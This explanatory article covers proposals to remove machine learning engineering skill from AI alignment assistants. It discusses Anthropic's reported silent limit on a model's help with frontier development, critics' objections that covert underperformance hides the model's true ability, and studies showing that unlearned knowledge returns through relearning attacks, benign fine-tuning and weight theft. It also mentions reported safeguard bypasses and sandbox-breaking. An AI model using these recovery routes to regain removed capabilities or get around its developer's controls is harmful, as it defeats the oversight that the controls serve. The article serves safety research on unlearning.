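# Recovering machine learning research skill after it has been removed from an AI model

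## What it would mean to remove AI research skill from a model

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. AI systems now do some of this research, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes automating an increasing share of it as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But an AI that can design and run experiments on other AI models can also help someone build a stronger model, perhaps before anyone knows how to make it safe.

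Removing AI research skill from a model could mean producing an AI that does only alignment research and lacks machine learning engineering skill, which is the ability to build, train, debug and improve AI models. It could read papers, reason about how systems fail, criticise safety arguments and suggest what to test, but it could not do much for a team trying to train the next generation of AI. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the skill is to restore. If an afternoon of further training or a textbook pasted into the conversation can restore it, the developer has made the model a weaker researcher and gained little protection.

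### Who has argued for it

Nobody seems to have worked out this exact proposal in full, and its parts come from different people. The fullest early statement of the general principle is a 2023 post on deep forgetting by Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher. Developers usually let a model learn whatever the internet contains and then train it to behave well. Casper pointed out that cleverly built prompts and small amounts of further training keep bringing the unwanted abilities back. He argued that a model in a high-stakes job should know only what the job requires, which also guards against failures nobody has foreseen. A developer can work from a whitelist, keeping only what the job needs, or from a blacklist, removing named subjects. Removing engineering skill from a model that does alignment research is an example of the blacklist approach. Casper also noted that research on editing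 models had dealt mostly with facts and tendencies, and he knew of little work on skills.

The idea of the research assistant comes from Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, who proposed in *alignment mvp* (2022) to build a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research. It need not surpass the best human experts, because machines work faster and in parallel, and because judging an idea is often easier than having one. Leike saw the main drawback as the risk that a similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress. He replied that machine learning research would probably become automated anyway, so the assistant might not change the overall pace. Anyone who accepts that reply has less reason to want the skill removed, unless other developers also hold back from automating machine learning research.

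In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu added that alignment research needs only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and that these should be easier to align than general ones. They conceded that even the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Neither text suggests deleting anything from a model.

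In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Fabien Roger imagined a developer training one model and deriving variants that know different things. Roger suggested removing information such as virology, facts about the laboratory that runs the model, and known software vulnerabilities, but made an exception for AIs doing conceptual alignment research, which need to know how a misaligned system might behave.

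Beren Millidge proposed a similar removal for a different reason in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*. Millidge argued that a model is less able to deceive its overseers if it has never read how training works or how they test for deception. Millidge answered the objection that alignment assistants need this reading by suggesting that developers could first check the model for safety and then train it on alignment research. This assumes the missing knowledge is easy to add later, in which case someone who wanted to misuse the model could also add it back.

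No developer appears to have built an alignment researcher without engineering skill, and existing automated researchers depend on that skill. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents built with Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a fix for one alignment failure, trains a target model for about 30 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, and repeats the cycle to improve scores on safety benchmarks. The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also propose ideas and run experiments. They outperformed human researchers on the problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

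Anthropic chose its tasks partly because fixes can be tested on a benchmark instead of being judged by fallible humans. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of the danger of automated alignment comes from "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An AI researcher without engineering skill would leave the experiments to others and spend more of its time on fuzzy tasks, which is a drawback of the proposal even if the removal is permanent.

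The closest public case is Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose product. Willison (2026) reported from the model's system card (the developer's published document on a model's tests and safeguards) that Anthropic limited its effectiveness on requests about frontier model development. Anthropic later changed the safeguard so that it falls back to an Opus model.

### Where a model's abilities come from

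A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The model learns most of what its weights encode during pretraining. It processes trillions of words, predicting each word from the ones before it, and after every batch an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for instance to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or a specialist.

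Fine-tuning can leave a model's original weights unchanged by training a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million values. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536 values, or about 0.4% as many. Fine-tuning this way takes much less computing power and memory, and whoever trains the adapter can attach or detach it.

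Unlearning is fine-tuning with part of its aim reversed. The developer picks a forget domain, the subject that the model is to lose, and a retain domain, everything that it is to keep. In gradient difference, which Roger calls a very common technique, training minimises

−L(forget) + α · L(retain)

where each L measures how badly the model predicts text from that domain, and α sets how much weight the developer puts on keeping the rest. The first term pushes the model to get worse at the forget domain while the second holds its other abilities in place. Data filtering acts earlier: the developer deletes or masks text on the subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it.

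A model can also draw ability from outside its weights. One source is the prompt, the text it receives with a request, including instructions, earlier conversation and attached documents. A model can pick up a method from the prompt and apply it at once, which researchers call in-context learning, but its weights do not change, so it loses the method when the text is removed. Another source is retrieval, which lets the model search for documents and read them as it works. The software that connects the model to a search engine is part of its scaffold, which may also let it run code, keep notes, attempt a task many times and hand work to other models.

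### Suppression and removal

A model that has been trained not to use its AI research skill can perform the same on research tasks as a model that never learned the skill. Training both models on a small part of the skill should reveal the difference, because the first would recover the rest as well, while the second would learn only the part it was taught.

A suppressed model's weights still hold the knowledge, but something stops the model from showing it. After removal, the model would have to learn the material again. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether they suppress knowledge or remove it. Filters and monitors around a model can only suppress knowledge, because they don't change the model itself. Training a model to refuse, or to prefer the answers that people prefer, has also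 mostly suppressed knowledge. Data filtering and some unlearning methods aim to remove it, although later tests have found traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge that can re-emerge.

*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Unlearning part of the training data means arriving at roughly the model that the developer would have got by retraining on the rest. If training on that part contributed to some other ability, the model must lose that ability too, to the extent that the retrained model would lack it. A technique that preserves the ability may be very useful, but it counts as suppression or editing rather than unlearning.

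Suppose F is every machine learning paper, tutorial and training script. A model trained without F would have less knowledge of how to train neural networks. It would probably also be somewhat worse at Python and applied statistics, and it would have much less knowledge of the systems that alignment researchers study. The proposal is to cause only the first of these losses, so it is editing by the strict definition. Nobody knows how large the other losses would be. Millidge doubted that removing alignment forums from the training data would hurt general ability, but was less sure about machine learning papers because there is some evidence that training on code improves models' reasoning.

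### What a forget domain could cover

Most published work on removal concerns bodies of knowledge such as virology. Machine learning engineering is more of a mixture, and some parts of it would be easier to single out for removal than others.

Factual knowledge is the easiest part of the skill to remove. It includes what a given optimiser does, which library function splits a model across several processors, and what learning rate suits a model of a certain size. These facts appear in papers, documentation and forum answers that a developer can find and label. Millidge guessed that leaving out the alignment forums and the machine learning preprints would remove about 80% of the material at issue in that proposal. Roger notes that facts are also the easiest part to test for.

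AI research skill also includes procedures. To write a training loop, an engineer loads a batch of data, runs the model on it, computes the loss, works out how the loss changes with each weight, updates the weights and repeats. Debugging the loop requires knowing what could make the loss suddenly climb, such as a learning rate that is too high, labels matched to the wrong inputs, or numbers too large for the format that stores them. Roger argues that most skills depend on information that a developer could remove in much the same way as facts. For example, writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing a recursive function requires knowing certain patterns. The argument assumes that the model cannot work out the pattern again for itself. Roger thought this was true of the language models of 2024, especially when they could not reason in writing, but it is a much less safe assumption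 for the models of late 2026.

Attempts to unlearn a skill are rare. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) credits Cheng and Amiri with the first framework for it, ToolDelete, which removes a model's ability to use a particular tool. A tool is much easier to delimit than the skill of finding out why a training run has failed, so a forget domain for AI research could probably cover the standard recipes but miss much of the troubleshooting.

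The model has to keep general programming and mathematics, because alignment researchers need to read code and check statistics. But a training loop is also largely ordinary code and some calculus. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may reconstruct an unlearned capability, such as chemical synthesis or cybersecurity, by recombining the harmless knowledge it keeps. Machine learning engineering seems at least as easy to reconstruct, since so much of the knowledge it draws on is harmless and would remain.

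Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described the same difficulty in general terms in *Epistemic exclusion* (2015). He asked how one could build an AI that predicts everything in the world well except the contents of your basement. Most facts connect to many others, so the AI might well construct something that is not technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. Likewise, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime will run into trouble when multiplying 3 by 111. Yudkowsky did allow that an imperfect exclusion may be good enough for practical purposes.

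The last part of the skill is judgement about experiments, which means deciding which of ten ideas deserves the available computing time, whether a small gain is noise, and whether a result on a small model will hold on a large one. Very little of this exists as text that someone could collect and label. Data filtering requires identifying the material behind a capability almost perfectly, and Siddiqui and colleagues describe tracing capabilities to particular data as an open problem. Unlearning can work with an incomplete set of examples, but it still needs some. Alignment researchers use the same judgement in their own experiments, so it is hard to see how a forget domain could include it without harming alignment research.

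A successful removal would therefore leave a model with roughly the abilities of a very good programmer and mathematician who has never studied machine learning, and people with that background enter the field every year.

### Who might bring the skill back

How much this matters depends on who is trying to restore the skill, and with what access.

| Party | Changes to the weights | Prompt and retrieval | Scaffold and other models |
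|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Any fine-tuning; may also keep the original model | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Someone holding the weights | Fine-tuning or an adapter, with their own data and hardware | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| A user with prompts and tools | None | Whatever the developer's filters let through | The tools on offer, plus any other model the user can reach |
| The model itself | None, unless its tools can start training runs | Whatever its search tool reaches | Whatever its scaffold lets it run or contact |

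A developer that unlearned the skill from a finished model has little need to recover it, because it probably still has the earlier version. Removal therefore restrains the developer only to the extent that its own rules or outsiders keep it from using that version. The developer is more likely to restore part of the skill by accident. This could happen if it later fine-tunes the model on logs of the model's own research, which are full of code and experimental results.

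If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, whoever holds them can discard every filter and monitor, and can fine-tune the model on public textbooks and code without seeing the original training data. Suppressing the skill offers little protection in this case, and security depends on how much data, computing time and expertise relearning takes.

A user is in a weaker position, but can still attach a manual, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, or take the model's answers to a second model that has the missing skill. Suppression that withstands clever prompting may be enough against a user, who cannot use training to recover the knowledge in the weights. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service loses some of that advantage, although it can still inspect the training data that customers send.

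The model itself can make up for the missing skill without any change to its weights. It can direct another model or a person who has the skill, or rederive the missing knowledge from what it still knows. This can happen without any hostile aim. An agent told to find out why a safety test fails may end up working out how training behaves because the task requires it. Roger accepts that removal cannot prevent a model from rediscovering information or learning it from the prompt, expects this gap to widen as AI improves, and would rely on monitoring to cover it. Restricting internet access would limit what a model can look up and whom it can contact, and OpenAI said in its 2022 plan that alignment research does not require unrestricted access. But an assistant that runs its own experiments, as Anthropic's agents do, must be able to start training runs, which would let it practise the skill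 that the developer removed.

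## Claude Fable 5 and its limits on frontier model development

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new language model to a small number of vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to the public as Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights and additional safeguards. Anthropic announced on page 13 of their *System Card* (2026) that Fable would be less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models (the most capable of their time). This is the only public case of a company limiting this skill in a released model.

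Anthropic's limit suppressed the skill while the model was running, and only on requests that a detection system flagged. It did not remove the skill from the weights. The case is still useful because Anthropic had to decide which machine learning work to restrict and then defend that choice to the people who do that work.

### The limit as first released

Anthropic replaced the original announcement two days later, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces it in full. The announcement gave three examples of restricted work: building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure that spreads a training run over many processors, and designing machine learning chips.

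Fable already had visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). These rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests on certain subjects. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Fable would still answer requests about frontier model development, but less effectively and with no notice. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It did not say how much worse the answers would be.

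The announcement named three methods as examples. The first, prompt modification, changes the text that the model receives. For instance, a developer could insert an instruction to give only general advice whenever a user asks how to divide a training run among thousands of processors. The knowledge needed for a detailed answer stays in the model, which could give that answer without the instruction.

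A steering vector changes the model's internal computation instead. At each layer the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A developer can record the activations on two contrasting sets of examples, such as expert and mediocre answers to the same questions, and take the average difference, v. Adding a multiple of v while the model runs turns the activations h into

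h + αv

and pushes the answers towards one set or the other. With α at zero the original model is back exactly, because v was never part of its weights.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes low-rank adapters and similar methods that leave the original weights unchanged. A developer could train an adapter on mediocre answers about training infrastructure and attach it only for flagged requests.

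Anthropic meant to intervene in a tiny share of requests and had to serve all the others with the same weights, so the skill had to stay in the weights. Whoever runs the model can restore the skill by leaving out the intervention. Fine-tuning tests measure how much training it takes to recover unlearned knowledge, so they would not apply here, because the skill was not unlearned.

As part of its work on model welfare, Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. With the launched version, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard. These results don't show whether the launched version impaired other abilities. But the prototypes' failures suggest that interfering with a model's computation to weaken one skill can also damage its reasoning, which alignment research depends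 on.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic expected a technical limit to also restrain developers who ignore the terms.

In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic had also seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. The limit was a precaution against a capability that Anthropic did not think fully existed yet.

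By November there was more reason for the precaution. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, Zvi Mowshowitz cited an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He also quoted a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing in which the company stated that it had met its own threshold for AI research and development. Anthropic based that judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

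These reasons explain why Anthropic restricted the model, but not why it hid the restriction. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* speculates that a visible notice tells anyone probing a safeguard that they have triggered it, while a slightly worse answer is hard to tell from an honest failure. But if secrecy makes a safeguard stronger, it is odd that Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse looks more dangerous. The post also raises this problem but does not resolve it.

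### The objections

Protests began within hours, and some came from safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Much of the anger was about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned". Lambert accepted the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, but asked why there was no such filter for AI research. Lambert suspected that Anthropic was protecting its market position.

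The secrecy also had practical drawbacks. Users can report a false alarm only if they can see it, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits such reports with much of the improvement in Anthropic's earlier filters. With a silent limit, Anthropic would lose most of that feedback, and the restriction could widen without outsiders noticing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics also worried about academic benchmarking. A researcher who tested Fable on a restricted subject could not have known whether a low score reflected the model's ability or the safeguard.

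Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of their statements. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He said the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Most such work falls outside the scope Anthropic described, so Neyshabur was assuming that the detection was much cruder than the description.

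Howard's objection is the hardest to answer, because it applies equally to a visible limit. If the aim is to slow AI development as a whole, a limit that exempts a leading developer only partly achieves that. Mowshowitz took the opposite view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with its own, even if some of those reasons were commercial, and that its serious mistake was the secrecy. Removing the skill from the weights would partly answer Howard's objection, since Anthropic could not use that model for frontier research either, though it would probably keep another model that could do the work.

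### The change to a visible fallback

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. In the announcement Willison quoted, the company promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

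Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, the switch to Opus is automatic and the user sees which model answered. Developers who use Fable through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. The revised card describes the classifiers as narrowly aimed and unlikely to affect the vast majority of AI research. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether. Lambert praised the quick change but did not think it restored trust.

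The fallback still leaves users with a model that is good at engineering, Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, Anthropic reported 80% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. The gap was wider on the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, another software benchmark, where Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. FrontierSWE gives models 20 hours for each task and includes some machine learning research, such as designing new training optimisers. Fable 5 ranked first on it and Opus 4.8 second, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

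None of these benchmarks measures frontier model development directly. But Opus 4.8 is also the model behind the automated alignment researchers that Anthropic described in August, which routinely train other models. A user whose request falls back to Opus therefore gets a weaker model than Fable, but one that still has considerable machine learning engineering skill. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had set off the fallback while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning preprint. The work was good enough that the commenter would have missed the change of model without the notice. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the classifier was catching ordinary research and that the loss in quality could be small.

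### What applies in late 2026

Anthropic has extended the restriction beyond the Fable line. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists frontier development among the classifier types for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It is less clear whether the restriction applies to later Fable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples when it introduces the model's safeguards.

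Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, in similar terms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards in Fable for cybersecurity and biology. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The article gives no separate figure for frontier development. The classifier probably still applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, because the less capable Opus 5 has it and Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* includes a refusal category for requests that could help develop competing AI models.

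Mowshowitz suggested that 5.2 might have a different kind of limit. METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI research and development than the released one, and Mowshowitz thought it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the release to stay below its threshold. If so, this limit could be in the weights, unlike the others. The only evidence is the difference in strength, which could have many ordinary causes.

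### Drawing the line around model development

Anthropic's restriction was much narrower than machine learning engineering as a whole. Its examples concern the infrastructure and hardware for very large training runs, and Anthropic meant to leave most AI research alone. However, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the many safety researchers consulted in the day after the release could tell whether their work would trigger the limit. This made them very hesitant to use Fable. The post gives safety training and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, as examples of work close to the boundary.

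A better classifier would not remove this overlap. An experiment on data filtering trains models from scratch, so it needs a pretraining pipeline, and much of the code would suit a team building a commercial model. The two projects differ in purpose and scale, which a classifier has to infer from the text it receives. The refusal category in Anthropic's guide depends on purpose because it concerns competing models, and Anthropic warns there that benign machine learning work can trigger it. According to Anthropic, the checks on Opus 5 also cover files, search results and stored memory. An assistant might therefore trigger a fallback just by reading papers about large training runs.

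A developer removing the skill from the weights would have to make the same distinction, and mistakes would be harder to fix. Anthropic changed its policy in a day and can keep adjusting the classifiers without retraining Fable. A developer would have to train the missing part back in if it had removed too much, or run the removal again if it had removed too little.

Classifiers also allow exceptions for particular users. Anthropic has verification programmes that give approved organisations access to Mythos for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it could in principle do the same for alignment researchers. If a developer instead removes knowledge of how to write a pretraining pipeline from a model's weights, that knowledge is missing for every user, and making exceptions would require a second version of the model or a removable module.

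### Dependence on the developer's service

The limit on Fable works only because Anthropic keeps the weights and controls the service that handles every request. The same weights give full answers without the classifiers, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers. A customer's access to the skill therefore depends on which of the two products they can use.

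An unrelated dispute that same week showed how much control this gives a developer. On 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable and Mythos, reportedly after Amazon found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July with a new system for detecting attempts to bypass its safeguards. A developer that had published the weights could not have withdrawn the model or made every user adopt the new safeguard.

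This control would stop working if someone stole the model's weights. In the June system card, Anthropic accepted that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The same weights contain the model's AI development skill, and a state able to steal them may also have the chips and engineers to use them. To protect against such an attacker, the developer would have to keep the skill out of the weights or put it in a module stored elsewhere.

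## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights

Questioning a model cannot show whether unlearning removed a skill or only suppressed it, so researchers have fine-tuned models on the unlearned material and measured how quickly the skill returns. But a model that improves quickly may be learning the material from the fine-tuning examples rather than recovering knowledge still in its weights, and nobody knows how many training steps would distinguish the two.

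*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduced a test that avoids this problem, and several later studies have adopted it. Researchers fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten facts, then ask it about others, chosen so that knowing the first set doesn't help with the second.

Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the finished weights should look no different whichever year is correct. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning procedure. Removal then means

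I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so the test estimates it.

### How Deeb and Roger's test works

The developer collects facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another, splits them at random into a training set T and a validation set V, and makes the model unlearn both. An attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Since T contains no information about V, a large rise in accuracy on V must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

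Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using four datasets.

| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, with different subjects in T and V | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with overlapping questions taken out | Pretraining |
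| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning, just before the experiment |

Each dataset had five groups of 157 facts. The attacker trained on four groups, or 628 facts, and tested on the fifth. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so an unlearning method could not succeed just by suppressing one phrasing of a fact.

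Deeb and Roger compared three unlearning methods, the first of which was gradient difference. The second, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's activations in a few layers when the text concerns the forget domain and is meant to leave them unchanged otherwise. The third trains the model on random incorrect answers. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, so this method would fine-tune the model on sentences that give the year as 1971, 1973 or 1978. For the main results, they allowed accuracy on retained material to fall by at most 5%.

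Their measure is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T) ÷ (accuracy of the original model on V after training on T)

Suppose the original model scores 80% on V after training on T. The unlearned model first scores 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so the unlearning appears to have worked. After training on T, it scores 72%. The recovery rate is 72 ÷ 80, or 90%, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. A model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of about 31% (25 ÷ 80) from guessing.

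For the three datasets learned in pretraining, every unlearning method had a recovery rate above 88%. Before retraining, gradient difference and RMU had cut accuracy sharply, while random incorrect answers had cut it less. On the Years dataset, retraining brought back most of the dates even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%.

They also checked whether the test could detect a model hiding each fact separately. They fine-tuned birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the weights. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on others the model was meant to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

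A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, but a low rate is weaker evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not uncover V.

### The corrected birthday result

In the first version of the paper, retraining also recovered the birthdays. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some invented people appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they fixed the dataset, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers, but stayed high for RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so the first two methods seem to have removed most of the information.

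Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily undo. The birthdays are also random, unlike the other facts, and a single dataset cannot separate the effect of randomness from that of late learning. Late learning is the likelier cause, though, because retraining recovered the exact years of historical events, which are nearly as arbitrary as birthdays. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) also links the success of unlearning to how the model first encoded the knowledge.

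Experiments that teach a model invented facts and then erase them are therefore likely to make unlearning look more effective than it is. If a developer fine-tuned a model on the manual for a fictional programming library, erased that knowledge and found no trace of it, the result would be weak evidence that the same method could erase knowledge of PyTorch, a real library for building neural networks that appears throughout the pretraining data. Models learn most of their engineering knowledge during pretraining, so results for pretrained facts are the better guide.

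### Why a little training recovers so much

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that unlearning adds an inhibitor, a mechanism that responds to the domain being unlearned and suppresses the answers. In this account, if one inhibitor covers the whole domain, training on any part of the domain switches it off, and knowledge of the rest returns.

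One test of the idea tried to create several inhibitors. The method divides the facts into groups A, B and C. It first unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Retraining the model on C should then disable only the last inhibitor, leaving A suppressed by the earlier two.

On hazardous-knowledge questions, retraining an ordinary RMU model on C raised its accuracy on A to 43%, while the layered version reached only 26%, about the level of guessing. The protection worked in only one direction, as the hypothesis predicts for a shared final inhibitor, and retraining the layered model on A brought C back to 50%, slightly more than in the ordinary one. The layered version also protected A less well when the attacker trained on plain text about the subject instead of questions. Training on C then raised accuracy on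 A to 36%. Someone restoring engineering skill would have plenty of plain text.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for an explanation in the model's activations. Across many texts, activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much of the variation they account for. The top few, called dominant components, reflect patterns that many texts share, while the minor components carry more of what is specific to each text.

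Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Using a simplified linear model of training, they estimated the share of the change that relearning reverses in component k:

recovery in component k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · t)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, t is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c · σₖ² · t is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses about 95% of the change. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, the same training reverses about 3%.

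The two explanations are compatible, since an inhibitor that covers a whole domain could well act through patterns that the domain's texts share. Under either explanation, 628 facts can restore access to many others because the attacker only has to undo a change that affects them all.

If engineering skill behaves the same way, an attacker would not need examples of every procedure to recover it. Fine-tuning on some training scripts might also bring back the ability to choose a learning rate or split a model across processors. No one has tested this on machine learning engineering, but its parts appear together in so much text that they probably share more patterns than unrelated dates do.

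### Recovery through harmless text

The text used for relearning need not contain dangerous material. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, called this benign relearning. They unlearned hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, another small open model, and then fine-tuned it on general paragraphs based on public articles. The paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 70 questions. The average score was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning with gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain term) and 5.2 after relearning.

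Some of that gain may be recovered fluency, because the unlearned model sometimes produced gibberish and almost any sensible training would improve on it. Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They trained a model on the Harry Potter books, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on excerpts that never mention Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily", but the fine-tuned model named Hermione again. Recovery was harder after longer unlearning.

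Hu and colleagues chose text related to the forgotten subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar sentence structure matters more. They made a model forget the names of some fictitious authors from a benchmark. They then fine-tuned one copy on other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born, and a second copy on questions asking for the full names of different authors. In one setting, the first copy recovered none of the forgotten names after many training steps, even though its training text contained them. The second recovered them after a few steps without seeing any of them.

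The benchmark uses invented facts learned through fine-tuning, so the birthday result is a reason for caution. Yoon and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier benchmark that included pretrained knowledge. The earlier study attributed recovery to relearning texts that shared subject matter with the unlearned material, but it had trained on some texts more than others. With equal training, related text lost most of its advantage, and in the Harry Potter test even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well.

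These results make it more likely that fine-tuning an alignment researcher on its own logs would restore the skill by accident. Code that trains a small classifier to detect deception has much the same structure as code that trains a language model, and that similarity may be enough to trigger relearning. Yoon and colleagues reduced recovery by rewriting the forget set in many sentence structures before unlearning it. Code can't be varied as much, because a program has to call the library's functions by their real names.

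Training a model further on the data it was meant to retain can undo unlearning. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. After the classifiers unlearned a set of unusual aeroplane pictures, their accuracy on those pictures was around 50%. Further training on only the retained pictures raised it to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. A classifier that had never seen the unusual pictures stayed at 50% after the same training, so the retained pictures alone do not explain the recovery. Image classifiers are very different from language models, but this comparison with a retrained model is cleaner than any available for a large language model.

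### How newer methods perform

Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearning was more robust when it moved the weights further from their original values, and they designed methods to do this. Xiao and colleagues instead developed minor component unlearning (MCU), which directs the changes into the minor components of the model's activations. MCU subtracts the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, so training is less likely to alter them.

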